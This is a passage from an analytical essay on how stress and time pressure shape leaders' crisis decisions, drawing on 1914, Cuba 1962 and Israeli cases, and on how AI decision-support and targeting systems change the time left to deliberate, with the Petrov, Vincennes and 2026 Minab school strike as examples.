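A good test would make people choose between urgent short tasks and a more valuable long one. Volunteers could have an hour for twenty short tasks and one long one. The short tasks would take three minutes each, earn one point each and expire at different times during the hour. The long task would take thirty minutes, earn twenty points and be due at the end. Doing every short task would score 20 points, while doing the long task and ten short ones would score 30. The researcher would pay for all the points at the same time, so that delay discounting could not explain a preference for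 the short tasks. The researcher would also state the point values at the start, so that nobody had to work out the consequences.

The researcher would then vary stress and workload separately. If stressed volunteers skipped the long task more often than calm ones with the same list, stress would be responsible. If calm volunteers also skipped it once the list of short tasks grew, workload alone would be enough to cause the skipping. The test would also need a version in which skipping the long task is correct, so that the researcher would not mistake sensible priorities for a short time horizon. For example, if each short task earned three points, doing all of them would earn 60, while doing the long task and ten short ones would earn only 50.

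Of the three meanings, looking fewer steps ahead has the best experimental support, more for time pressure than for stress. The evidence that acute stress makes people value later outcomes less is weak, although a modest effect remains possible. Crowding out is very plausible in a government that has more urgent work than hours to do it, but that argument is based on workload arithmetic, and the discounting experiments are not evidence for or against it.

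## What leaders did in real crises

Researchers use records left by leaders who feared that a war was about to start to study those leaders. They have often compared the crisis of July 1914, which ended in a world war, with that of October 1962, which ended peacefully.

### July 1914

On 28 June 1914, a Bosnian Serb killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia, and in early July its ally Germany promised it unconditional support (the "blank cheque"). An attack on Serbia was likely to draw in Russia and then its ally France, but at first many officials did not expect a wider war. *The 1914 Case* (Holsti, 1965) quotes Sir Arthur Nicolson of the British Foreign Office, who doubted that Austria would do anything serious and expected the crisis to pass.

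Austria-Hungary gave Serbia a 48-hour ultimatum on 23 July and declared war on 28 July. The Kaiser wrote that same day that every reason for war had gone. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August, and Britain entered the war on 4 August. More than five weeks passed between the assassination and Britain's entry, but the war spread across Europe in the last week.

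Some of the decisions were careless. On 25 July the Tsar approved a plan to mobilise four military districts and the Black Sea fleet, and added "and Baltic" by hand. None of his ministers pointed out that mobilising the Baltic fleet was a hostile act towards Germany. That fleet was no match for the German navy, but the Kaiser seems to have felt threatened. When his chancellor asked him to leave the German fleet in Norway, he refused, because he thought Russian torpedo boats could block the way into the Baltic within sixteen hours. In London, Winston Churchill asked the Cabinet on 1 August to call out the naval reserves. The Cabinet did not agree, but he gave the order anyway.

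### Holsti's count

Holsti wanted to know whether stress had changed how these leaders thought. He used content analysis, in which researchers sort the statements in documents into categories and count them. The documents came from the archives of Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany and Russia. He expected that as stress rose, leaders would treat time as more important and think more about the immediate future than the distant one. He also expected them to see their own alternatives differently from those of their opponents. Agreement between the coders who sorted the statements was 0.87, where 1 would be perfect.

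Leaders wrote far more as war approached, so Holsti divided the crisis into twelve periods with about the same volume of documents each. The early periods are longer than the ones just before the war. To test the prediction about time, he ranked the periods by how often leaders treated time as a factor in their decisions. He then compared the periods from 29 July to 4 August with those from 27 June to 28 July.

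The test counts how often an earlier period outranks a later one. If each group had six periods and every later one ranked above every earlier one, the count would be zero. A random ordering would have a 1 in 924 chance of producing that result.

In a later summary that George quotes, Holsti reported that as stress increased, time pressure mattered more in the leaders' decisions and they concentrated on immediate consequences. They often disregarded information that did not fit what they expected or wanted. They saw few alternatives for themselves and their allies, and fewer as the crisis went on, but thought their adversaries were relatively free to choose. Holsti concluded that they felt less and less responsible for their actions.

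The Kaiser told the Tsar that the Tsar could still avert disaster. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, wrote that mediation could begin if only Germany would "press the button". The Kaiser thought Britain could calm everything at once by telling Russia and France that it would not help them. All of them may have been right about what the other governments could do. If any one of these governments could have stopped the war, their only mistake was thinking that their own could not.

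The rank test can show that the last week was different, but not that stress caused the difference. Armies were mobilising by then, and even a calm minister would have written about deadlines and the next day's events. The twelve periods are also consecutive parts of a single crisis, so anything that grew steadily through July, such as the share of messages about railways, would pass the same test.

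Another objection is that leaders may not have believed what they wrote. A government that says it has no choice shifts the blame for a war to its opponent. It may also gain a bargaining advantage, because the opponent then has the last chance to avoid disaster. Holsti checked this by looking separately at the most private documents, such as the Kaiser's notes in the margins of his papers, and found much the same pattern. This is good evidence against public posturing, though it does less to rule out the possibility that leaders were also trying to persuade their own colleagues, or themselves.

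In a later book, *Crisis, escalation, war*, Holsti (1972) compared the hostility in the documents with share and bond prices, gold movements, wheat futures, exchange rates and interest rates. This is a sensible check because investors had money at stake and no reason to posture for diplomatic effect. But markets respond to the danger of war, so even a close match would not show how frightened any minister was, or whether fear affected his judgement.

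### Mobilisation plans and earlier decisions

Leaders in 1914 may have seen few alternatives because their armies had prepared few. When Russia tried to mobilise against Austria-Hungary alone, its generals objected that they had no plan for that. One of them, Dobrorolski, explained that once the moment for mobilisation had come, "there is no going back". The Kaiser tried at the last minute to fight only in the east, but Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told him it was impossible because nobody could improvise an army of a million men. If Moltke was right, being calmer would not have given the Kaiser more options.

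Some officials also deliberately removed alternatives. After helping pressure the Tsar into ordering general mobilisation, the Russian foreign minister, Sazonov, told the general in charge to smash his telephone and disappear for the day so that the Tsar could not change his mind. Moltke urged Austria-Hungary to mobilise against Russia at once while his own government was trying to restrain it. Both men did this because they knew there was another option and wanted to prevent it.

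Rigid plans explain why leaders felt trapped, but not why they thought their opponents were free to choose, since the opponents had rigid plans too. Stress could account for that mistake, but so could ignorance, because a government knows its own army's timetable much better than its enemy's.

A more basic objection is that governments had decided on war, or at least accepted the risk of it, before the stressful week began. Holsti cites the sociologist Theodore Abel, who concluded in 1941 that governments decide to fight after carefully weighing their chances, and long before the fighting starts. Germany's blank cheque to Austria fits this view. Germany gave it early in July, when the pressure was still fairly low. In *After Sarajevo*, Zagare uses a model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others do, and finds that the promise was a reasoned choice given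 what German and Austrian leaders believed.

The Austrian chief of staff, Conrad, also seems to have been thinking years ahead. He said that war would have been an open game in 1908–1909 and that the chances were still good in 1912–1913, but that now it was "a sheer gamble". His urgency came from comparing his country's prospects over several years, so a leader can feel short of time while still thinking about the long term.

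Some evidence also counts against the idea that leaders calculated carefully. An earlier study of the German documents found that German leaders knew they could not win a war on two fronts, and Admiral Tirpitz wrote in his memoirs that the government had been convinced of this from the start. German leaders may have gambled that Russia would stay out. The evidence best fits a calculated risk in early July, followed by a week in which leaders under great pressure, with inflexible plans, failed to find a way out. Stress may have contributed to that failure, but it probably does not explain why Austria-Hungary and Germany took the risk.

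### October 1962

On 16 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Intelligence specialists thought the missiles would be ready to fire in about ten days. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, George writes that one of Kennedy's first decisions, and perhaps a momentous one, was to use the time available and not let anyone hurry him. His most vocal advisers at first called for an air strike. By 20 October Kennedy had instead chosen a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine and announced on 22 October. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw the missiles.

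If Kennedy had had to decide on the first day, he might well have bombed Cuba. The blockade gave Khrushchev time to respond, and Kennedy could still order an air strike later. But Kennedy could wait only because American aircraft had photographed the sites before the missiles were ready, and because he kept the discovery secret for six days.

The two governments also seem to have understood each other better than the governments of 1914 did. Holsti, Brody and North (1964), in *Measuring Affect and Action in International Reaction Models*, found that each side perceived the other's actions fairly accurately and responded at a similar level. When one side tried to delay or reverse escalation, the other generally noticed and did the same.

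*Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises* (Winter, 2003) also compared the two crises by counting references to power in reports of what each side had said. In 1914, British and German newspapers and diplomatic documents exaggerated these references when reporting the other side's statements and toned them down when reporting their own side's. This made the other side seem more threatening than its actual words did. American and Soviet newspapers did not follow this pattern in 1962.

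Lower stress among the leaders of 1962 does not easily explain these differences, since Kennedy put the chance of disaster at "between 1 out of 3 and even" (Allison, *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*). But the crises differed in many other ways. Two governments dominated in 1962 instead of five or more, and nuclear weapons made the danger of a mistake obvious. *At the Brink of Nuclear War* (Kim and Martín, 2021) uses Kennedy's secret tape recordings to examine how American policy also depended on whether the United States could feasibly punish an opponent that was able to strike back with nuclear weapons. A leader who rejects an attack because the opponent could strike back in this way may simply be making a sound judgement.

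In 1914, too, leaders may have had more time than they thought. Holsti points out that no country could then destroy an enemy's ability to fight back with one sudden blow, but during the last week leaders came to believe that their enemies could do this and meant to. He argues that being able to wait helps only if a government thinks waiting is better than acting at once and believes its opponent thinks so too. Kennedy seems to have preferred waiting, and by the end of the Cuban missile crisis he and Khrushchev probably each believed that the other did too.

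Kennedy's decisions may have a better reputation than they deserve because the Cuban missile crisis ended peacefully. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a review of recent scholarship, reports that historians increasingly see the crisis as both a lucky draw and a near-catastrophe. A United States Institute of Peace publication reports that Kennedy was often only dimly aware of what was going on elsewhere, and quotes an essay that compares the government's changes of policy to the swaying of "an accomplished (or lucky) tightrope artist". The Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* recounts that the two governments kept arguing behind the scenes for weeks after 28 October about Soviet bombers in Cuba and inspections of the withdrawal.

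### Leaders who could not cope

Some of Kennedy's advisers suffered badly. His aide Theodore Sorensen wrote that he had seen how fatigue "can numb the good sense as well as the senses" of normally articulate men. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, recalled that the crisis brought out unexpected strengths in some people but overwhelmed others. In 1984 a former high official told George that two important members of the advisory group had become passive and unable to do their jobs. Colleagues noticed and took over their duties.

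The official did not name them, and he spoke 22 years after the event. If the story is accurate, it suggests that a group can survive the collapse of some of its members. George argues more broadly that a visible breakdown gives others a chance to step in. A leader who still seems to be functioning but has stopped listening to unwelcome information may do more damage, because nobody sees a reason to intervene.

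George lists several other leaders who were overwhelmed:

- Joseph Stalin apparently became depressed for a time after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.
- Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli chief of staff, temporarily gave up his duties during the crisis that led to the war of June 1967. He was suffering either from stress or from nicotine poisoning.
- India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, became mentally and physically incapacitated after his country's military defeat in 1962.
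- Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, did too after his country's defeat in 1967.

In most of these cases, the leader collapsed after the disaster, as Anthony Eden did after Suez, so the collapse cannot have caused it. The exception is Rabin, who broke down while his government was still deciding whether to fight. These cases are evidence that crises can disable leaders, but we can learn little from them about whether stressed leaders cause wars.

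Such breakdowns also seem to be uncommon. George notes that people who reach high office have usually learned to cope with hard decisions on the way up. Government departments can limit the damage by taking authority away from someone who is ill while leaving him in office. A chief of staff, such as Rabin, has a deputy who can replace him for a day or two, but replacing a president or prime minister in the middle of a crisis is much harder.

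### Israel in 1967 and 1973

Michael Brecher tested the idea that stress harms decisions more broadly. In the 1979 article that Boin reprinted, he examined 57 Israeli decisions in two crises. The 1967 crisis began with rising tension with Syria and Egypt and led to Israel's attack on 5 June. The 1973 crisis began shortly before Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. Brecher and another specialist on Israel classified each decision by features such as whether it had a precedent and whether leaders reached it by rational calculation, feeling or routine. Their agreement averaged 0.85.

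The table groups the decisions by how much stress Brecher thought the leaders were under.

| Stress | Decisions | Without precedent | Rational | By feeling | Routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Rising | 9 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Higher | 11 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Highest | 12 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Declining | 20 | 13 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

Unprecedented decisions became more common as stress increased, which is evidence against the idea that stress made leaders fall back on familiar responses. Past experience still influenced many decisions when stress was at its peak. Leaders also kept gathering information. In the most stressful week before the 1967 war, the Israeli government put off for the second time its decision on whether to fight, and sent Meir Amit, the head of its intelligence service, to Washington to find out how the United States would react.

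Brecher's results call for some caution because he inferred stress from leaders' perceptions of threat, time pressure and the likelihood of war instead of measuring it directly. The most stressful periods were also the most unusual, so leaders may have made unprecedented decisions simply because they had no precedent to follow.

Brecher also used the two crises to test 23 hypotheses from earlier research, and reported that he found support for more than two-thirds of them. The evidence supported the hypotheses that leaders under stress feel a greater need for information, think more rigidly and care more about the immediate future. Six hypotheses failed in at least one of the two crises. Three of these were that governments centralise decisions, make them in smaller groups and rely on temporary groups. The other three were that leaders choose before they have enough information, assess consequences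 inadequately and, under time pressure, make worse choices.

The two crises supported much of the theory about how leaders think and communicate under stress, but not its main claims about bad decisions. The one partial exception is that Brecher found support for an inverted U in how carefully leaders consider alternatives.

Four years earlier, Shapiro and Gilbert had listed as well established the finding that time pressure makes people consider fewer alternatives, decide too soon and make more wrong choices. To count a finding as well established, they required at least two methodologically sound studies, and either research on the effect in real decisions or their own judgment that it seemed "intuitively applicable". A finding could therefore qualify without anyone having observed it in a real crisis.

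Other case studies also cast doubt on the idea that crises generally lead to bad decisions. George cites the first four volumes from Brecher's project, which found that the quality of decisions often improved in important respects, or stayed high or acceptable. But judgements of quality differ. Janice Stein and Raymond Tanter studied Israel's decisions before the 1967 war and found them rather mixed. A historian who knows that Israel won quickly may also be inclined to think its leaders decided well.

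Israel's leaders made one of the most damaging decisions on Brecher's list when their stress was lowest. Between 26 September and 4 October 1973, they put off further discussion of the Arab military threat until 7 October, which turned out to be the day after the attack. Brecher rated decisions by how important they seemed to leaders at the time, and he put this one at the bottom of the scale. He listed the cost of mobilisation and a "rooted belief" among the influences on it. More alarm would have helped these leaders, as Janis and Mann's theory would predict for people who see no serious risk in carrying on as before.

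### Integrative complexity

Suppose one of Kennedy's advisers sees only one explanation for what the Soviets are doing, that they want a base for an attack. A second adviser sees two, saying that they may want a base but may also want to protect Cuba. A third connects the two explanations by adding that the Soviet response to a blockade will depend on which aim matters more to Khrushchev.

Psychologists call this quality integrative complexity and usually score it from 1 to 7. *Finding uncommon ground* explains that a flat statement scores 1, while one that sets contrasting ideas side by side scores 3. Higher scores require the writer to explore how the ideas relate. The score doesn't measure accuracy, so someone who said in 1938 only that Hitler wanted war would have scored 1 despite being right.

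In 1977 Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock applied this measure to leaders' messages in five crises. Complexity was lower in the two crises that ended in war (1914 and Korea in 1950) than in the three that ended peacefully (Morocco in 1911, Berlin in 1948 and Cuba in 1962). As the crises approached their climax, complexity fell in 1914 but rose in the Cuban crisis. The Cuban result suggests that leaders can think in more complex ways even when a crisis is becoming more dangerous.

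Later research has found similar drops in complexity. Emelin and Enikolopov (2025), in *Hostility and Cognitive Complexity*, describe a study in which the complexity of American and Soviet foreign policy statements between 1945 and 1983 fell significantly around outbreaks of war. *Liberals lecture, conservatives communicate* cites evidence that the complexity of statements by Tony Blair and George W. Bush fell after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that Rudolph Giuliani, the mayor of New York, used simpler language during crises.

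These findings fit the idea that stress simplifies thinking and that simple thinking makes war more likely. But deciding on war could also simplify a leader's language, because a leader who has already decided has less reason to discuss the opponent's point of view. If the German government accepted the risk of war in early July 1914, its simpler messages later that month might have resulted from that choice.

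The language of a speech also depends on its audience, and after an attack a president speaks less to officials and more to a frightened public. *Liberals lecture, conservatives communicate* points out that American presidents' speeches became simpler over the years as their audience shifted from a small political elite towards the public. Bush may therefore have used simpler language after 11 September without thinking any less carefully. Private messages or recordings of meetings are better evidence of how leaders think, if researchers compare them with similar material from calmer times.

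McCormick (1975) measured Israeli perceptions of threat and time pressure in public documents from 1967 and 1973, and compared coding by hand with coding by computer. Using a computer can make the scoring more consistent because it applies the same rules to every sentence, but it cannot show whether a minister meant what he wrote.

Complexity scores also leave out the argument itself. In *Strategy Choices of Foreign Policy Decision Makers*, Gallhofer and Saris studied documents that Dutch leaders wrote at the start of the First World War. They turned each leader's argument into a decision tree, a diagram of the options and their possible consequences, and looked for the rule that best explained the choices. They settled on an adapted version of Herbert Simon's satisficing rule. The same leaders may have decided this way in peacetime too, so the finding is not evidence that the crisis changed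 their reasoning.

### Choosing crises by how they ended

Researchers tend to study crises that ended in war, which can make stress look more dangerous than it is. Suppose leaders are under severe stress in 80 out of 100 crises, and a tenth of all crises end in war whether the leaders are stressed or not. Leaders will then have been severely stressed in eight of the ten crises that ended in war and in 72 of the 90 that ended peacefully, which is 80% of each group. A historian who studies only the wars may wrongly conclude that stress caused them.

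*Time Pressure and War Initiation* (Paul, 1995) uses selected cases to illustrate how time pressure can lead states to start wars. Such cases can make a mechanism believable, but they don't show how often leaders feel the same pressure and keep the peace. Suedfeld and Tetlock partly avoided this problem by including peaceful crises, though five crises is a very small sample.

The crisis of late 1912 is a useful comparison for 1914 because it involved most of the same governments. In an interview for Cambridge University Press, the historian John Röhl argues that Europe came much closer to general war that winter than historians have recognised, and that on 8 December the threat of British intervention deterred Germany at the last minute. If he is right, a clear warning from Britain may have mattered more than how well German leaders coped with stress. In 1914 Grey did not make Britain's position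 clear until late July.

A fairer test would randomly sample crises from a collection such as the International Crisis Behavior Project's, which includes crises regardless of how they ended, and have coders who don't know the outcome score leaders' private messages. Even then, averages might not be the best guide for policy. Holsti observed that if the pattern of 1914 appeared in only one crisis in ten, a social scientist might reject his hypotheses, but in the nuclear age one such case would be too many.

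## How machine-speed conflict cuts the time left to deliberate

In July 1914 the governments of Europe had days to find a way to avoid war, and in October 1962 Kennedy deliberated for six days before announcing the blockade of Cuba. Leaders may have far less time in machine-speed conflict, where automated systems sense, plan or act faster than people can follow step by step. Armed forces already use decision-support systems, programs that sort information or recommend actions while a person keeps formal authority. Supporters and critics disagree about whether these systems give commanders more time to think or less. The answer depends mostly on what happens to the time the software saves.

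### The arithmetic of deliberation time

A decision window runs from the first sign of a threat to the last moment at which a response would still work. Leaders can't spend all of it thinking. Sensors have to detect the threat, people or computers have to work out what the signals mean, somebody has to pass the result up and the order back down, and forces have to carry the order out. Deliberation time is what remains:

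deliberation time = decision window − sensing − processing − relay − execution

In a hypothetical case, a government has 20 minutes to respond to an approaching attack. Processing takes 10 minutes, and sensing, relay and execution together take another 5, so the president has 5 minutes to think. The government then installs an AI system that cuts processing to 2 minutes, which gives her 13 minutes. Later the opponent installs a similar system, which lets it prepare attacks faster and with less visible warning. This cuts the time to respond from 20 minutes to 8 and leaves the president 1 minute to think.

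Her own system worked as promised throughout. AI raises the time available from 5 minutes to 13 if the opponent carries on as before, but cuts it to 1 if the opponent speeds up too. Much of the dispute over whether AI gives people more time to deliberate is about which of these assumptions is realistic.

Deliberation time also shrinks by a larger proportion than the window does, because the other steps take as long as before. With the AI system in place, halving the window from 20 minutes to 10 would cut the president's time from 13 minutes to 3, a loss of more than three-quarters.

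The formula is a simplification. The president may start thinking before the analysts have finished, which would give her more time than it predicts. The formula also doesn't measure how well she uses that time, and she might use it badly if she is frightened.

### Why each side speeds up

Suppose the opponent is in the same position, and each government has to decide whether to install the software. The table gives one government's deliberation time in minutes.

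| | Opponent has no AI | Opponent has AI |
|---|---|---|
| Government has no AI | 5 | −7 |
| Government has AI | 13 | 1 |

A negative number means the window closes before the government can respond. Installing the software gives the government more time whatever the opponent does. It gets 13 minutes instead of 5 if the opponent doesn't install it, and 1 instead of −7 if the opponent does. The opponent faces the same numbers, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both install the software and get 1 minute each, although they would have had 5 each if neither had installed it.

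A government that only suspects its opponent has sped up will still plan for a window of 8 minutes. Shanahan (2025) similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the mere perception that a state is putting AI into its nuclear command systems could be destabilising. Shanahan is a retired American general who once ran the Pentagon's main project on AI for intelligence analysis.

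In this example speeding up is a defensive step that both sides regret, but many commanders want speed for its own sake. KTVZ quotes Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, on how sharply AI is raising the pace at which commanders have to observe, decide and act, and adds that whoever completes that cycle fastest has an advantage. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said in a video quoted in Newswav's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI* that AI tools help leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". For a commander who thinks this way, the purpose of the software is to leave the opponent less time to respond. That makes sense in an air campaign, but it is more dangerous in a confrontation that both sides hope to end without fighting, because an opponent with one minute left to decide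 may attack before finding out whether it needs to.

The dilemma arises only if one side's software shortens the other side's time to decide, which it doesn't always do. Software can't make a long-range missile fly faster, so if flight time sets the limit, both sides could install faster analysis and still have 13 minutes. AI might still reduce the time indirectly. Shanahan warns that systems able to find missile submarines and mobile launchers could make a government doubt that its weapons would survive a first strike, giving it a reason to use them early.

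### Whether the saved minutes reach the decision-maker

Even if the decision window stays the same, leaders may not get the extra time that AI detection is supposed to give them. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, consider a proposal to use AI to detect nuclear missile launches, and point out that somebody would have to check its output. They give three reasons why checking would be slow. A good average record doesn't show whether a particular alarm is one of the rare mistakes. AI systems sometimes make errors that a person looking at the same image would never make. And it is often hard to find out why a system reached its conclusion.

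In the invented example, the AI system saves 8 minutes of processing. If checking its output takes 3 minutes, the president still gains 5. If checking takes 8 minutes, she gains nothing, and if it takes longer, she loses time.

People still need to check alarms from a highly accurate warning system, because nuclear attacks are so rare. A system that looked for an attack once a minute and wrongly reported one only once in a million times would raise a false alarm about every two years. No country has launched a nuclear missile attack in the eight decades since nuclear weapons first existed, so almost any alarm from such a system would be false.

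Amoroso and colleagues show that checking AI's work could cancel the time it saves, but they do not measure how long the checking takes. People have to check the work of human analysts too, so only the extra checking counts against AI. Some checks can also run in parallel, as when one team looks at radar while another looks at satellite data. The objection is strongest when the only way to check an alarm is to redo the analysis by hand.

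Commanders also lose the time that software saves them when they fill it with more decisions. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish this shortage of time, which commanders induce, from the "inherent" shortage in nuclear warning, where missiles leave little time to decide. Their example is Israel's bombing of Gaza, as the magazines +972 and Local Call reported it from unnamed military sources. Software raised the targeting division's output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Officers said their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced, and one said he spent about 20 seconds on each before approving it, mainly to make sure the target was a man. If these accounts are accurate, the enemy did not force that pace, and commanders could have used the software to examine 50 targets a year far more carefully.

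### Minutes, days and weeks

Heads of government have the least time to decide under launch-on-warning, which means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. Amoroso and colleagues put the usual time from launch to impact at less than 30 minutes. Detection, assessment, the call to the leader, the order and the launch must all fit within that time, and Shanahan writes that the timeline may shrink to "mere minutes". Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

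Shanahan adds that in other nuclear crises leaders may have days or weeks. Kennedy had about ten days before the missiles in Cuba would be ready, so saving 8 minutes of processing would have made no difference. Software might have helped him in other ways, such as by going through more photographs.

A government may spend a week discussing a blockade, and in the same crisis the officers on one of its ships may have two minutes to decide whether an approaching aircraft is hostile. A mistake about the aircraft can undo the week's work. In a long crisis, officers well below the head of government therefore face most of the time pressure, as they did in each of the three cases that follow.

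### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow when satellite data indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad, and Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. Within minutes, he correctly reported a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of missile engines.

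Petrov gave several reasons for his decision in later interviews. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles rather than five. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar showed no missiles, although it could not have detected any for some minutes. None of this was conclusive, and he put the odds that the attack was real at about even.

Stanislav Petrov used knowledge from outside the warning system to judge that the alarm was false. Studying the satellite data for another ten minutes would have taught him nothing, because the data were wrong and would still have shown the same five missiles. His deliberation time was useful because he spent it asking whether the report made sense.

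Petrov's decision may not have prevented a nuclear war, though people who tell this story often say it did. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for radar to confirm the attack. Most of what we know comes from Petrov himself, many years later. He is famous because he guessed correctly. If the attack had been real, the same decision would have used up several of the few minutes Soviet leaders had.

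It is hard to say whether a modern AI system would have helped Petrov. Software that compared the satellite signals with cloud cover and the angle of the sun might have identified the alarm as false at once. But Petrov doubted the satellites partly because they were unproven, and an officer whose system had been accurate for ten years would have less reason to question a false alarm.

### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

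On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, whose airport served both airliners and military aircraft. The crew mistook the plane for an Iranian F-14 fighter. About seven minutes after take-off the ship fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracked aircraft by radar and guided the missiles, had followed the airliner correctly. Its recordings show the plane climbing steadily at a normal speed for an airliner, but crew members told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending towards the ship and speeding up. Investigators could compare what the screens displayed with what the crew said about them, so we know more about this mistake than about most made in a crisis.

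Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, found that Rogers decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after first learning that the aircraft might be a threat, and that this shortage of time played a significant role. He also concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major part. In his account, one operator reported a military identification signal that probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. After the crew heard "F-14", some of them interpreted later information as confirming the report.

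The crew reported the opposite of the altitude information on their screen, which attentional narrowing alone does not explain. If they had merely stopped looking at the altitude, they would have reported nothing about it. Their error looks more like the behaviour of the Dutch police officers who expected a gun and began to shoot before they had confirmed one.

Fogarty's evidence for stress is weaker than his evidence for the error. Nobody had measured stress, so he inferred it afterwards from the circumstances and witness accounts. The equipment may also have contributed to the error. The screens gave altitude as a number and did not clearly show whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to remember earlier readings and compare them. Later analysts have also suggested that the system reassigned the airliner's original track number to a different aircraft, which was descending.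 If so, even a calm operator who looked up the old number would have got accurate readings for the wrong plane.

Accurate data reached the ship almost at once, but the crew failed to relay it correctly from the screen to Captain Rogers, so faster processing would not have helped him. Another few minutes might have saved the airliner if someone had used them to recheck the altitude, but Rogers thought he was about to come under attack and was also directing a gun battle.

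### Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of an American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab during lessons. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), the local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, 120 of them pupils. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died.

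The school stood on land that had once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the school gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that a play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. But at the time of the strike, the American targeting database still listed the building as part of the base. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, says that an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not linked to the main database.

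Planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the Pentagon relied on it to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Anthropic's language model Claude ran inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn statement by the Pentagon's chief AI officer that a government version of xAI's Grok had also supported work in Maven that sent munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

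These reports establish that AI helped to select targets in the campaign, but not that Claude, Grok or any other part of Maven proposed the school. Just Security reported that a preliminary inquiry blamed out-of-date coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency, and that officials thought an AI-assisted system was unlikely to have caused the error. The sources in Semafor's early account, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, also blamed people.

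Later reports gave AI a larger role. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) relays a Bloomberg account of the Pentagon's internal investigation. Officials who knew the findings described a chain of failures that included old intelligence, a misclassified site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, as 凤凰网 also reports. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

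The two sets of accounts are compatible, because a system that works correctly can still contribute to a mistake if people skip a check they think the software has already done.

It is less clear how the missing flag fits with what CNN's sources said. Cohen reported in July, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the databases did contain warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Two sources said senior commanders bypassed these warnings for the sake of "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war. Only the full investigation could settle how the two accounts fit together. The warnings may have been about the age of the records in general, while the note about the school stayed in the unconnected system, or different people may have made different mistakes.

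### How much review the school received

Cooper said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Nobody has made public, though, how long anyone looked at the Minab target or what they looked at. Semafor reports that specialists can compare old and new satellite images for signs of change, but military experts told it they did not know whether anyone had asked for such a comparison. A reviewer who had only the old record would have had little reason to doubt it.

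The pace suggests there was little time to deliberate. The United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as it could have processed before Maven, according to Just Security. That is about one every 86 seconds. Assuming 20 teams shared the work equally (the real number is not public), each would have had about 29 minutes per target, compared with nearly five hours at the old rate. These figures may exaggerate the haste. Armed forces prepare many targets weeks or years before a war starts, so somebody may have approved the school as a target long before that morning.

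There were also fewer people to object. Soon after he took office in 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth drastically scaled back a Pentagon office that Congress had created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians (Michigan Public, 2026). A fully staffed office might also have overlooked the school, but its purpose was to prevent such mistakes.

### Keeping speed apart from bad data

Old data and haste both seem to have contributed to the targeting of the school at Minab. The record was wrong for about a decade, and the analyst's note sat in the wrong system for more than six years. Machine speed did not cause either failure. If the database had been correct, planners would have had no reason to put the school on a target list, however fast they were working.

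A slow review might not have saved the school either. A reviewer who spent five hours reading the old record would still have seen a military building. As with Petrov's satellites and the reports about United 93, more time helps only if people use it to consult a different source. A recent photograph would have been enough, because images from as early as 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch.

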